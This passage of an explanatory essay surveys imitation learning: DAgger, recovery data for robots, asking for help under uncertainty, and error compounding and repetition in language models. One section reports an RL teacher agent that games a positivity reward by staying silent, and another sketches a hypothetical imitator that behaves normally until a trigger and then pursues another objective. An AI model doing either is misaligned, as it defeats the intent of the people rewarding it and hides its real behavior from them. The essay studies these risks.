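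Corrections could add nothing to what recorded demonstrations provide. Suppose the candidates disagree only about one rare starting position. Neither the expert nor the clone chooses where a run starts, so an online label for that position would arrive no sooner than a recording of it.

Foster and colleagues still expect online labels to help in practice, and think existing theory is too coarse to explain when they do. The two game experiments that made DAgger well known almost certainly did not meet the requirement that the candidate policies include the expert's own.

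### The kart and Mario

Ross and colleagues had a person steer a kart around a track that floats in space in the racing game Super Tux Kart. The learner was a linear controller that computed its steering from a weighted sum of the color values in a 25-by-19-pixel image. Each of 20 rounds added one lap, or about 1,000 labels. Plain cloning did not improve with more of the person's laps, because most were very similar and contained no mistakes to recover from. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off the track after 5 rounds, and never after 15.

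The expert in Super Mario Bros. was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the result of each action. The learner's input was a grid of cells around Mario, and its output was a separate decision on whether to press each of four buttons. It trained for 20 rounds, with 5,000 labels in each, on randomly generated stages about 4,250 units long.

Plain cloning often left Mario stuck against an obstacle, and more data didn't help. The expert, a planner, always jumped from some distance away, so its recordings never showed what to do right beside an obstacle. With DAgger, Mario got stuck in the early rounds, the planner labeled those states, and later policies got free. The best version let the planner act half the time in the second round and halved that share each round after, and it traveled 3,030 units on average. When the learner acted alone from the second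 round, the average was 2,980, possibly because many early labels came from Mario standing in one place.

The kart result shows that a clone can benefit from corrections without learning a map, a destination or a plan. The kart's policy was a weighted sum of about 1,400 color values, which is too simple to represent any of these, but it kept the kart on the track.

The Mario policies could have got past obstacles in stages that nobody had labeled without learning anything more general than a response. The grid is centered on Mario, so an obstacle directly to his right activates much the same inputs in every stage, and the response "if blocked on the right, jump" would be enough in all of them.

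### Takeovers and deliberate disturbances

DAgger's labeling step is awkward for people because a person who turns the wheel while the learner is driving gets a delayed response from the car, or none, and may start to steer unnaturally. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) therefore lets the human decide when to take over. The human then drives back to safety without interruption, and only this driving is added to the training data.

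Kelly and colleagues compared three training methods on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. The car left the road six times and collided once with plain cloning, left the road once and collided once with DAgger, and did neither with the version that used human takeovers. The researchers caution that they had too little driving data for firm conclusions.

In another approach, the learner never acts during data collection. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) adds random disturbances to the expert's commands, so that the expert has to correct them while demonstrating. To set the size and direction of the disturbances, the designer trains a first policy, measures how its actions differ from the expert's on recorded states, and makes the disturbances resemble those errors. Zhang and colleagues later used disturbances for a similar purpose.

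Four people used DART to train a robot to push objects aside and reach a mustard bottle. Each gave 10 ordinary demonstrations and then 30 more with each method. Plain cloning succeeded 49% of the time. Adding noise with three times the measured variance raised this to 79%, while six times the variance gave 72%, perhaps because that much noise was too hard for the people to correct.

In four simulated walking and running tasks, DART matched DAgger and collected data much more safely. On the simulated humanoid, DART's disturbances reduced the expert's reward by only 5%, whereas the policies DAgger ran during training received over 80% less reward than the expert.

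DART's clones learned to recover without anyone labeling the clones' mistakes, so recovery seems to depend on whether the data include states like the ones the clones will reach. This fits the idea that corrections widen coverage, but it doesn't rule out that they also teach a goal.

### Teaching robots to go back

Some newer methods deliberately teach actions that undo progress. In *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a human takes over when a robot is about to fail and moves it back to a familiar position. The human then completes the current step of the task, and the run ends. Ordinary robot data contain few such retreats. Hu and colleagues found one in only 3.68% of the episodes they sampled from DROID, a widely used dataset.

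A two-armed robot trained with RaC on 5 hours of data put a shirt on a hanger and hung it up in 78.3% of 60 trials. An earlier system reached 75% on a similar task with about 89 hours of ordinary demonstrations. RaC also did better than HG-DAgger-style takeovers, in which the human mostly continued the task from wherever the robot had ended up.

Hu and colleagues attribute the benefit to the robot being able to try again. If each attempt succeeds half the time and the robot can always retreat, it fails four times in a row only 6% of the time. They found that policies from later rounds of training retreated more often in their successful runs and also succeeded more often. But the later policies had also trained on more data, which weakens the evidence that retreating caused the improvement.

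The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent. In *FAR*, Hao, Syed and colleagues (2026) returned a robot's arm to its starting pose after each failure, left the objects where they were, and ran the same cloned policy again. On a simulated task called PokeCube, the clone succeeded 36.0% of the time with one attempt and 37.3% with up to five, whereas five independent attempts would have given about 89%. Some starting positions may have been hopeless, but the clone also tends to repeat its mistake. On a door-opening task, by contrast, retries raised success from 46.7% to 80.7%.

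Hao and colleagues then adjusted the policy after each failure, making the actions that seemed responsible less likely, and added small random movements. Average success across six tasks rose from 59.1% with plain retries to 63.4%. The adjustment lets the policy learn from its own failed attempts, which a clone trained only on expert actions never does.

Recovery data can also teach a clone to make mistakes. If a recording shows the robot turning out of the corridor by mistake and then going south to get back, a clone that copies the whole recording learns the wrong turn as well as the correction. Liufu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RePO-VLA*, warn that it may even learn the mistake as the cue for the correction. They first train only on the part after the mistake, and later add the full recordings with labels that mark the mistake as low in value. Their complete method raised success under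 disturbances from 20% to 75%, but cutting the recordings was only one part of it. DAgger avoids this problem because it stores the action the expert would have taken in each state, not the one the learner took.

### The second side room

Suppose the expert has labeled the side room "south", and the robot later slips into a second, unlabeled room where the corridor lies to the north. A floor plan in its input shows the layout. The label from the first room conflicts with two rules that ordinary demonstrations in the corridor could never have ruled out: always going east and heading for the hall. But several other rules still fit both the demonstrations and the label.

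A third room helps to distinguish learning a goal from learning only more responses. The robot enters from the north, and the door jams behind it. A west door leads back to the corridor, and an east door opens right beside the dock.

| Rule that fits the label "south" | Second room | Third room |
|---|---|---|
| Leave by the south door | South, into a wall | South, into a wall |
| Undo the last move | North | North, into the jammed door |
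| Return to the nearest familiar place | North | West |
| Go to the dock | North | East |

Three of the four rules lead to the correct choice in the second room, so choosing correctly there wouldn't show that the clone had learned the expert's goal.

Some recovery methods teach the policy to return to familiar places. In RaC, a colored overlay on the operator's screen shows where the grippers spent their time in the original demonstrations, so the operator knows where to return them. *Interactive Diffusion Policy* (Son, Kang and colleagues, 2026) builds the rule into the controller. Its robot arm swerves away from approaching people and objects, which can leave it in a position that no demonstration contained. A learned model predicts how each possible movement would change the camera view, and the system favors movements that bring the view closer to one from the demonstrations.

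The arm completed its task in 91.3% of trials with obstacles. It returns to the demonstrated path because of a distance measure that the designers chose, although it looks to an observer as if it is determined to finish the job.

### How varied corrections could favor a goal

With only one labeled room, "leave by the south door" is probably the simplest rule. More labeled rooms could change this if their exits differ. Suppose, roughly, that a list of exits takes two bits per room, enough to pick one of four directions, while a rule for finding the way to the dock from the floor plan takes 60 bits however many rooms there are. The list is shorter for ten rooms, at 20 bits, but a hundred rooms would need 200, so a learner biased toward short explanations should switch to the rule. That rule would also work in rooms without labels.

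The switch depends on how varied the rooms are. If the corridor lay south of all hundred rooms, "go south" would still fit every label and take two digits to encode. If the way to the dock always led through the corridor, every label would fit both "go to the dock" and "return to the nearest familiar place".

Real networks don't count digits, and a large one can memorize a lot, as He and colleagues' star-drawing network did when it had few training points. A robot policy may likewise memorize corrections, and learn a general rule only when given far more of them than anyone has yet collected.

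DAgger also stops adding variety to the training data once it succeeds. The expert labels the states the clone reaches, and a clone that has learned to stay in the corridor no longer reaches side rooms. In HG-DAgger's last round of training, Kelly and colleagues collected fewer new labels than planned because the car rarely needed help. By then the clone may have learned the goal or just enough responses to avoid needing help. DAgger's guarantee applies equally in both cases because it concerns only the clone's error on the states it reaches. A designer could get more variety by deliberately starting the robot in unfamiliar rooms.

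### What the recovery experiments show

The clearest measurements come from *EgoRecovery*. Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026) started robots in failed positions, such as with an object misaligned, and counted how often the robots completed four tabletop tasks, with 20 trials each.

| Training data | Success from normal starts | Success from failed starts |
|---|---|---|
| 50 robot successes | 37.5% | 0% |
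| The same, plus 300 human successes | 45.0% | 0% |
| 50 robot successes and 50 robot recoveries | 56.3% | 52.5% |
| The same, plus 300 human successes | 63.8% | 65.0% |
| 50 robot successes and 50 robot recoveries, plus 300 human recoveries, full method | 80.0% | 85.0% |

The human examples show people doing the task with their own hands, which is about ten times faster to record than operating the robot.

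The robot failed all 80 trials from failed starts, and 300 more demonstrations of people succeeding made no difference. This is evidence against the idea that ordinary demonstrations had already taught it a goal it could pursue from anywhere. It may have had the goal but lacked the skill to recover. Whichever it lacked, 50 recovery demonstrations were enough for it to succeed about half the time.

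The human successes helped once the robot had some recovery data, but perhaps only because they improved how it executed the ordinary steps. A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the task, so a robot that executed those steps better would finish more often after recovering, even if it had not combined the successes and the recovery data into a goal.

Ge and colleagues also limited what the robot could learn from human recoveries. The full method reduces each one to four numbers that describe how much movement remains and how it unfolds over time, but not its direction. A separate output estimates whether the robot needs to recover. The robot had to learn the direction from its own data, and without robot recoveries, human recoveries raised the success rate on failed starts to only 8.8%. So the human recoveries mainly taught the robot when to correct and by how much.

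The tests started the robot in new failed positions, but these came from the same kinds of failure as those in the training data. This resembles putting the robot in a new spot in the labeled room. Ge and colleagues don't claim that the human data can replace robot data for qualitatively new recovery skills.

These experiments suggest that corrections enlarge the set of states the clone can handle. They don't rule out that corrections teach a goal, because none of them tests the clone on a type of failure that was left out of the corrections and requires a different response.

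An experimenter could test this directly by giving two groups of clones the same number of labels, from five rooms for one group and from 200 for the other, with exits in every direction and some shortcuts to the dock. The experimenter would then try both groups in new rooms and calculate MEG, which measures how well a goal predicts behavior, for the goal "reach the dock". If corrections only widen coverage, success should depend on how closely a new room resembles a labeled one. If variety teaches the goal, the clones trained on 200 rooms should take a shortcut like the third room's east door even when no labeled room looks similar.

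### Asking for help

A clone that can't tell which rule is right doesn't have to guess if it can stop or ask for help. The simplest way to teach this is to add "wait for help" to its actions. An expert who sees the robot at the top of the stairwell could then label that state "wait for help", an action that no ordinary demonstration contained.

But the clone copies this label like any other, so it has the same problem as in the second room. It may learn to wait at stairwells, in dim light, or whenever its speed is zero. The cloned cars that stopped and never restarted had learned to wait, but not which event should end the wait.

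A designer can avoid this by basing the decision to ask on uncertainty. Kelly and colleagues trained several networks on the same data and used the spread of their outputs to measure uncertainty. They set a threshold by averaging the uncertainty at the moment the human took over, using the last quarter of the takeovers. In simulation, a car that started in a state below the threshold had about a twelfth as many collisions per meter as one that started above it. They suggest switching to a more cautious controller when uncertainty is high, but didn't test this.

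Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, give a version with a proof. Their imitator keeps a list of possible models of the demonstrator, each weighted by how well it has predicted the demonstrator so far. At each step, the imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any model with substantial weight assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator what to do.

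For example, suppose one model gives "north" 90% and "south" 10%, while another gives them 60% and 40%. The imitator goes north with probability 60%, goes south with probability 10%, and asks with probability 30%.

In the first side room, the models "always go east" and "go to the dock" have no action in common, so the imitator is certain to ask. The answer "south" eliminates "always go east". In the second room, "leave by the south door" and "go to the dock" lead to different actions, so it asks again. The imitator needs an answer only where the remaining models lead to different actions, so it never has to settle whether the demonstrator has a goal.

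Cohen and colleagues prove that the imitator's questions become rarer over time, though they may never stop. They also prove that an event that would have been extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in control throughout remains unlikely with the imitator in control, provided the world responds the same way to both. Unlike DAgger's analysis, the proof doesn't assume that the learner can start over after a disaster. This matters in a building with a stairwell, where DAgger may have to let the robot fall in before the expert can label the states that follow.

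The toy example is a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. The imitator considers about half a million models of how the agent chooses. Over 32,768 time steps, about 12,300 of which included a request, it asked for help about 487 times on average, or on roughly 4% of the requests. No client quit in any of the 20 runs. The theorem's guarantee is much weaker. If the models start with equal weights, its upper limit on the total amount of asking is a 51-digit number.

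The proof also requires that the list include a correct model of the demonstrator, which Cohen and colleagues acknowledge is often unrealistic when the demonstrator is a person. A practical version would probably compare several trained networks, as Kelly and colleagues did. If those networks share an inductive bias, they may all have learned "leave by the south door". They would then agree in the second room, and the robot would push against the wall without asking.

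## Whether language models trained only to imitate drift differently

The robot policies that replayed recordings and the cloned cars that never restarted had learned from a narrow set of tasks. Language models learn from an enormous range of writing, by authors with almost every kind of aim. If broad data makes a clone less likely to fall back on default actions and more likely to pursue its demonstrators' goals, language models are a good place to look for that change.

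### Text generation as behavior cloning

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the new state is the text with that token added. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token in text that people wrote, using the same logarithmic loss as other clones with discrete actions. Researchers call a model with only this training a base model. Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on chosen examples, such as records of a stronger model using software tools. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) treats supervised fine-tuning as behavior cloning.

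During training, a language model predicts each token from text a demonstrator wrote. When it writes by itself, it predicts from its own earlier output, including any mistakes. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) calls the resulting build-up of errors exposure bias. The cause is the same covariate shift that affects robots, but a robot that gets back to the corridor is in a familiar state again, while a language model's mistake stays in its input.

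The model also processes its own tokens as if a demonstrator had written them. If it happens to write that cheeseburgers are on the menu, it then treats that sentence as evidence that they are. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) calls this self-delusion, and *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, explains it with a game like this one. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, and an expert who knows which is which always opens the prize box. A clone without this knowledge picks a box at random. But in the recordings of the expert, the opened box always held the prize, so once the clone has picked the left box, it predicts with certainty that the prize is there, when the true chance is one half.

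Scale AI's *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections* measured drift directly by comparing a student model's runs with its expert's. The difference grew over successive turns, while the difference among the expert's own runs stayed close to zero.

Most models in use today were not trained only to imitate. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues describe the leading models as reinforcement learning agents that a penalty keeps close to a predictive base model. Reinforcement learning rewards outcomes, so when a leading model persists in pursuing a goal, that doesn't show what imitation alone produces. Base models are the best evidence of that. Fine-tuned models are weaker evidence because researchers often start from a model that has already had some reinforcement learning.

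### LeCun's argument

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, argued in 2023 that generating text one token at a time can't work for long answers. If each token has a probability ε of leaving the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

$$P(\text{correct})=(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates how fast the chance of a correct answer falls as the answer gets longer. With an error rate of 1% per token, the chance halves about every 70 tokens, and with 0.1%, about every 700. Better training slows this decline, so the model can manage longer answers, but never eliminates it.

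Miranda accepts the algebra and questions three assumptions behind it, namely that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent, and that nothing can repair them. The last matters most. *Faith and Fate* (2023) analyzes a process in which a wrong state returns to a right one with probability c at each step. The chance of being right then levels off at

$$\frac{c}{c+\varepsilon}$$

If a model makes an error with probability ε = 0.01 at each token and repairs an existing error with probability c = 0.09, the chance that it is free of unrepaired errors never falls below 90%, however long the text. Without repair, that chance would be 37% after 100 tokens and about 0.004% after 1,000.

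*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) instead disputes the constant error rate, arguing that errors concentrate in a few key tokens. Suppose 50 tokens in 1,000 each have an error rate of 1% and the rest 0.001%. The whole text is then correct about 60% of the time. A uniform error rate with the same average also gives about 60%, so concentrating the errors does not by itself make long answers more reliable. It helps only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text.

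An online debate, *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, includes a subtler version of the argument. Suppose each token the model writes is, on average, 5% less likely in human writing than in the model's. After 200 tokens, the whole text is nearly 30,000 times less likely as human writing than as model output, so long generated texts always end up off-distribution in this sense. The reply was that two human authors would diverge in the same way without either writing nonsense. The divergence matters only if the model fails to continue sensibly from unfamiliar text.

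One participant expected the answer to depend on the training data. The internet is full of small grammatical slips followed by correct text, so a model can learn to continue correctly after a slip. The internet has far fewer examples of corrections in fields where people think in private and publish only the result.

LeCun's argument has not held up as a forecast about token-by-token generation. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list that pairs words with numbers, then asked them to add up the numbers for a long series of words. GPT-5 could handle 2,176 words with at least 80% accuracy. If errors could not be repaired, that would require an error rate of about 0.01% per word. GPT-5 writes one token at a time like any other language model, but it was not trained only to imitate, so the result does not show how well imitation alone copes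 with long outputs.

### A language task with permanent mistakes

Foster and colleagues included a small language task in their tests of whether clones do worse on longer runs. The model received the start of a string of round, square and curly brackets and had to close every open bracket in the right order, using exactly H symbols. The expert was a small transformer trained on this task, and the clone was a network with the same architecture but new starting weights, trained on the expert's output. The reward was 1 if the finished string was valid and 0 otherwise.

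For a fixed number of demonstrations, the clone fell further behind the expert as H grew, unlike the clones in Walker2d and Beamrider. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the expert's policy becoming harder to learn. As evidence, they show that a rough measure of complexity, based on the size of the expert network's weights, also grew with H. Their theory guarantees no dependence on horizon only if the learning problem stays equally hard, so the result doesn't contradict it. But the complexity measure is too indirect to rule out that compounding errors contributed.

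LeCun's assumption that errors are permanent holds exactly in this task, because no later symbol can fix a wrong closing bracket. In ordinary prose, a writer can add "that's wrong" and continue, so results from bracket strings may be weak evidence about essays or tool use.

### Repetition loops

The best-known failure of self-generated text is repeating itself. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman et al., 2020) described how language models that always choose highly probable continuations tend to repeat the same phrase over and over. People's writing is less predictable, and picking at random among the more probable tokens made the models' text much more natural.

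Later work traced part of the mechanism behind repetition in language models. Components called induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and favor whatever came next there. This helps the model reuse a name or follow a pattern in examples, but *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes evidence that repetition results when these heads dominate the output. Neurons in the middle layers tend to detect a repeating pattern, and neurons near the top drive the model to copy it. *LoopGuard* (2026) notes that a loop can reinforce itself and be hard to leave. The copying helps explain this, since each copy adds another example of the pattern.

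Researchers still disagree about where loops come from. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) contrasts explanations based on the training text with explanations based on the trained network. One team trained versions of GPT-2 on text sorted by how repetitive it was and found that more repetitive training text went with more repetitive output, which supports the explanations based on training text. The two kinds of explanation are compatible, since repetition in the text also affects whether induction heads form in the network.

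Repeating text in a loop is a default behavior, but it differs from the constant output that Kang and colleagues found in image networks. A language model that fell back on the best constant prediction would produce "the", "of" and commas in proportion to their frequency. A looping model copies from the text already in its context, much as a driving policy in a stopped car copies its previous action. An extrapolated goal or a tendency to keep options open would not explain why a model writes the same sentence a hundred times.

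### Whether models repair failed steps

Language models also get stuck in loops when they act as agents, issuing commands and reading the results. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) ran base models on software tasks. Occasionally a model kept repeating the same action without making progress, or submitted its work before making any useful edit, and did not recover by itself. The evaluators therefore allowed one short hint to try something else and ended the run if the repetition resumed.

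Fine-tuning on good examples doesn't fully remove the problem. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes a customer-support agent that learned from a teacher model's runs. In about 5–7% of cases, it repeated a tool call that had returned nothing, even after receiving a message that it had already made that call. To teach the agent to recover, the developers inserted repeated calls into recorded runs, excluded those calls from the training loss, and trained it only on what should come afterwards.

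*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) attributes small models' repetition of failed calls to copying rather than a failure to understand the error message. The usual record of a failure contains the failed call word for word, so the model can copy it. Keeping the diagnosis but leaving out the failed call could cut the rate of repetition to zero. If so, the model already had the information it needed for a better action, but its tendency to copy outweighed that information. The robot policy π0.5 had a similar conflict between an object's current position and a stored association.

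Sinha and colleagues found a related effect in a version of their adding task that gives one word per turn. They replaced some of the model's earlier answers with wrong ones and measured its accuracy on turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was, and this was true of larger models too. Errors therefore make later errors more likely, whereas LeCun's formula treats them as independent, so in this respect the formula is too optimistic. Versions of the Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering were unaffected even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made these versions less likely to continue patterns in the text. These versions also worked out each answer without referring to earlier ones, which may also have helped.

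Language models often fail to correct errors in their own output that they can correct when the errors are presented as someone else's. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tested models on the same errors under both conditions and found an average blind spot of 64.5%. Models used far more words that signal a correction when the error was presented as someone else's, 179.5% more on one set of math problems. Adding a word such as "But" or "However" after a model's own error could trigger a correction, so the models had the ability to correct themselves. The paper attributes the blind spot to fine-tuning data, which contain few examples of a writer correcting a mistake midway.

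Pretraining alone can produce some ability to recover from errors. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) planted errors in chains of reasoning and tested models at different stages of pretraining. With more training, the models more often pointed out an error and still reached the right answer. They had not yet had any reinforcement learning, so they must have learned this from prediction on broad data. On one code-reading task, however, the gain in self-correction was small, and models learned to flag errors before they learned to fix them.

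### An imitator in an unprecedented situation

Cohen and colleagues ask what an ideal imitator would do in an unprecedented situation. Their imitator is Bayesian. It assigns a probability to every computer program that could be generating the demonstrator's actions, and shorter programs get higher initial probabilities.

Suppose the best program describes a careful driver. Another program copies that driver exactly until a red door first appears, then pursues some other objective by any means available. If no recording contains a red door, the recordings never change the odds between the two programs, as with the "human" and "optimal" explanations of a driver's routes. If the second program is 15 bits longer, its weight stays at 1/32,768 of the first program's. When a red door appears, the imitator gives at least that much relative weight to behavior the driver would never show.

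More data rules out particular triggers, since a red door, for example, eventually appears in the recordings. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has yet to happen grows extremely slowly, so simple triggers remain available.

A chance of 1 in 32,768 hardly matters if someone samples from the imitator, but it does if a designer uses the imitator to restrain a reinforcement learning agent, as developers of language models do. The usual penalty limits how far the agent can raise the probability of its behavior above the probability the imitator gives it. With a limit of 10 nats, the natural-logarithm unit of this penalty, the agent can do something in every conversation that the imitator would do in about one in 22,000.

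In the experiment, a reinforcement learning agent played a teacher, and the base model Mixtral played a student. The agent earned more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum. With a limit of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, and the student also said nothing. With a limit of 10 nats, the agent did this less consistently. An automated judge preferred the base model's teaching to the 20-nat agent's in 88.7% of comparisons.

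Most of the penalty came from the first few silences. Further silence added almost nothing to it, because Mixtral had come to predict silence by then. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." The base model was evidently much more likely than a person to continue the silence once it had begun, as it is with a repetition loop.

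The experiment supports a general bias toward simple behavior, which could be pursuing a goal but could equally be doing nothing. It doesn't confirm the most worrying part of the theory, that effective pursuit of reward is simple enough to get substantial weight, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to reward. It also doesn't show that clones drift into silence on their own, since the agent needed reinforcement learning to find this behavior.

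### Teachers that grade the student's own text

The counterpart of DAgger for language models is on-policy distillation. A student model writes an answer, and a stronger teacher model scores each token by how likely the teacher was to write it at that point. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, which credits DAgger as an inspiration, uses the score

$$\ln \pi_{\text{teacher}}(a\mid s)-\ln \pi_{\text{student}}(a\mid s)$$

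where s is the student's text so far and a is its next token. If the student gave the token a probability of 40% and the teacher 2%, the score is about −3. DAgger would instead record the token the teacher preferred.

Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter base model on 400,000 of a teacher's solutions, after which it solved 60% of a set of competition math problems. On-policy distillation with about 77,000 prompts then raised its score to 70%. To reach 70% by plain imitation would have taken an estimated 2 million prompts and 9 to 30 times as much compute. Fu, Huang and colleagues say on-policy distillation is increasingly common in training reasoning models and agents. *Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026) applies it at an earlier stage of training.

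In one example from Thinking Machines Lab, a student model treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher penalized the tokens that began this reasoning but not the wrong final answer, which was entirely predictable from the preceding text. At least in this case, the scores trained the student to avoid the mistake but not to recover from it. *ReTerm* (2026) addresses recovery directly by having the teacher take over after the student's failed attempts at command-line tasks and keeping about 10,000 good recoveries as training examples.

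Li and colleagues compared on-policy distillation with plain imitation and DAgger on 466 real software problems.

| Training | Problems solved, 4-billion-parameter student | Problems solved, 8-billion-parameter student |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Plain imitation of the teacher | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| DAgger | 27.3% | 29.8% |

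They also measured how far the smaller student's token probabilities were from the teacher's on text the student had written. With plain imitation, the distance fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. With DAgger, it stayed near 0.10. More demonstrations made the student trained with plain imitation drift further, as they did for some cloned driving policies.

Plain imitation still removed most of the worst loops, in which a run ended with nothing submitted. The smaller student had about 36 such runs out of 466 before training and about three after plain imitation. On-policy distillation and DAgger left similarly few. The teacher's runs presumably contained enough failed commands followed by different ones for the student to learn to try a different command after a failure.

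### Which demonstrator the text implies

Broad data seems to give language models more than default behaviors. Base models get better at correcting planted errors without any reward for being right, and a model that corrects such errors is not replaying a fixed sequence. But it's less clear that the model is pursuing a demonstrator's goal in new states, partly because it learned from millions of people rather than a single demonstrator. The text so far determines whose behavior it should predict.

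This may explain why mistakes lead to more mistakes. A transcript with forty wrong sums looks like the work of someone who is bad at sums, so another wrong answer is a good prediction. Sinha and colleagues describe the effect as a drift toward a personality that makes errors. The clone may be extrapolating faithfully, but from a less competent demonstrator than its user had in mind. This explanation would also account for some of the blind spot, because people usually delete their own mistakes before publishing, while reviewers correct other people's mistakes in public.

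Broad training data probably move a model's behavior part of the way toward extrapolated goals when the context resembles purposeful human work, but the model probably relies on copying when its own output stops resembling that work. Even its successful repairs could be copied, since broad data contain so many corrections. A stronger test would give a base model a failure it can't fix in a familiar way. For example, it could work in a made-up programming language where undoing an error takes a command that appears only in the manual. If the model found and used that command, and changed its choice when the manual changed, copied corrections would explain its behavior much less well.
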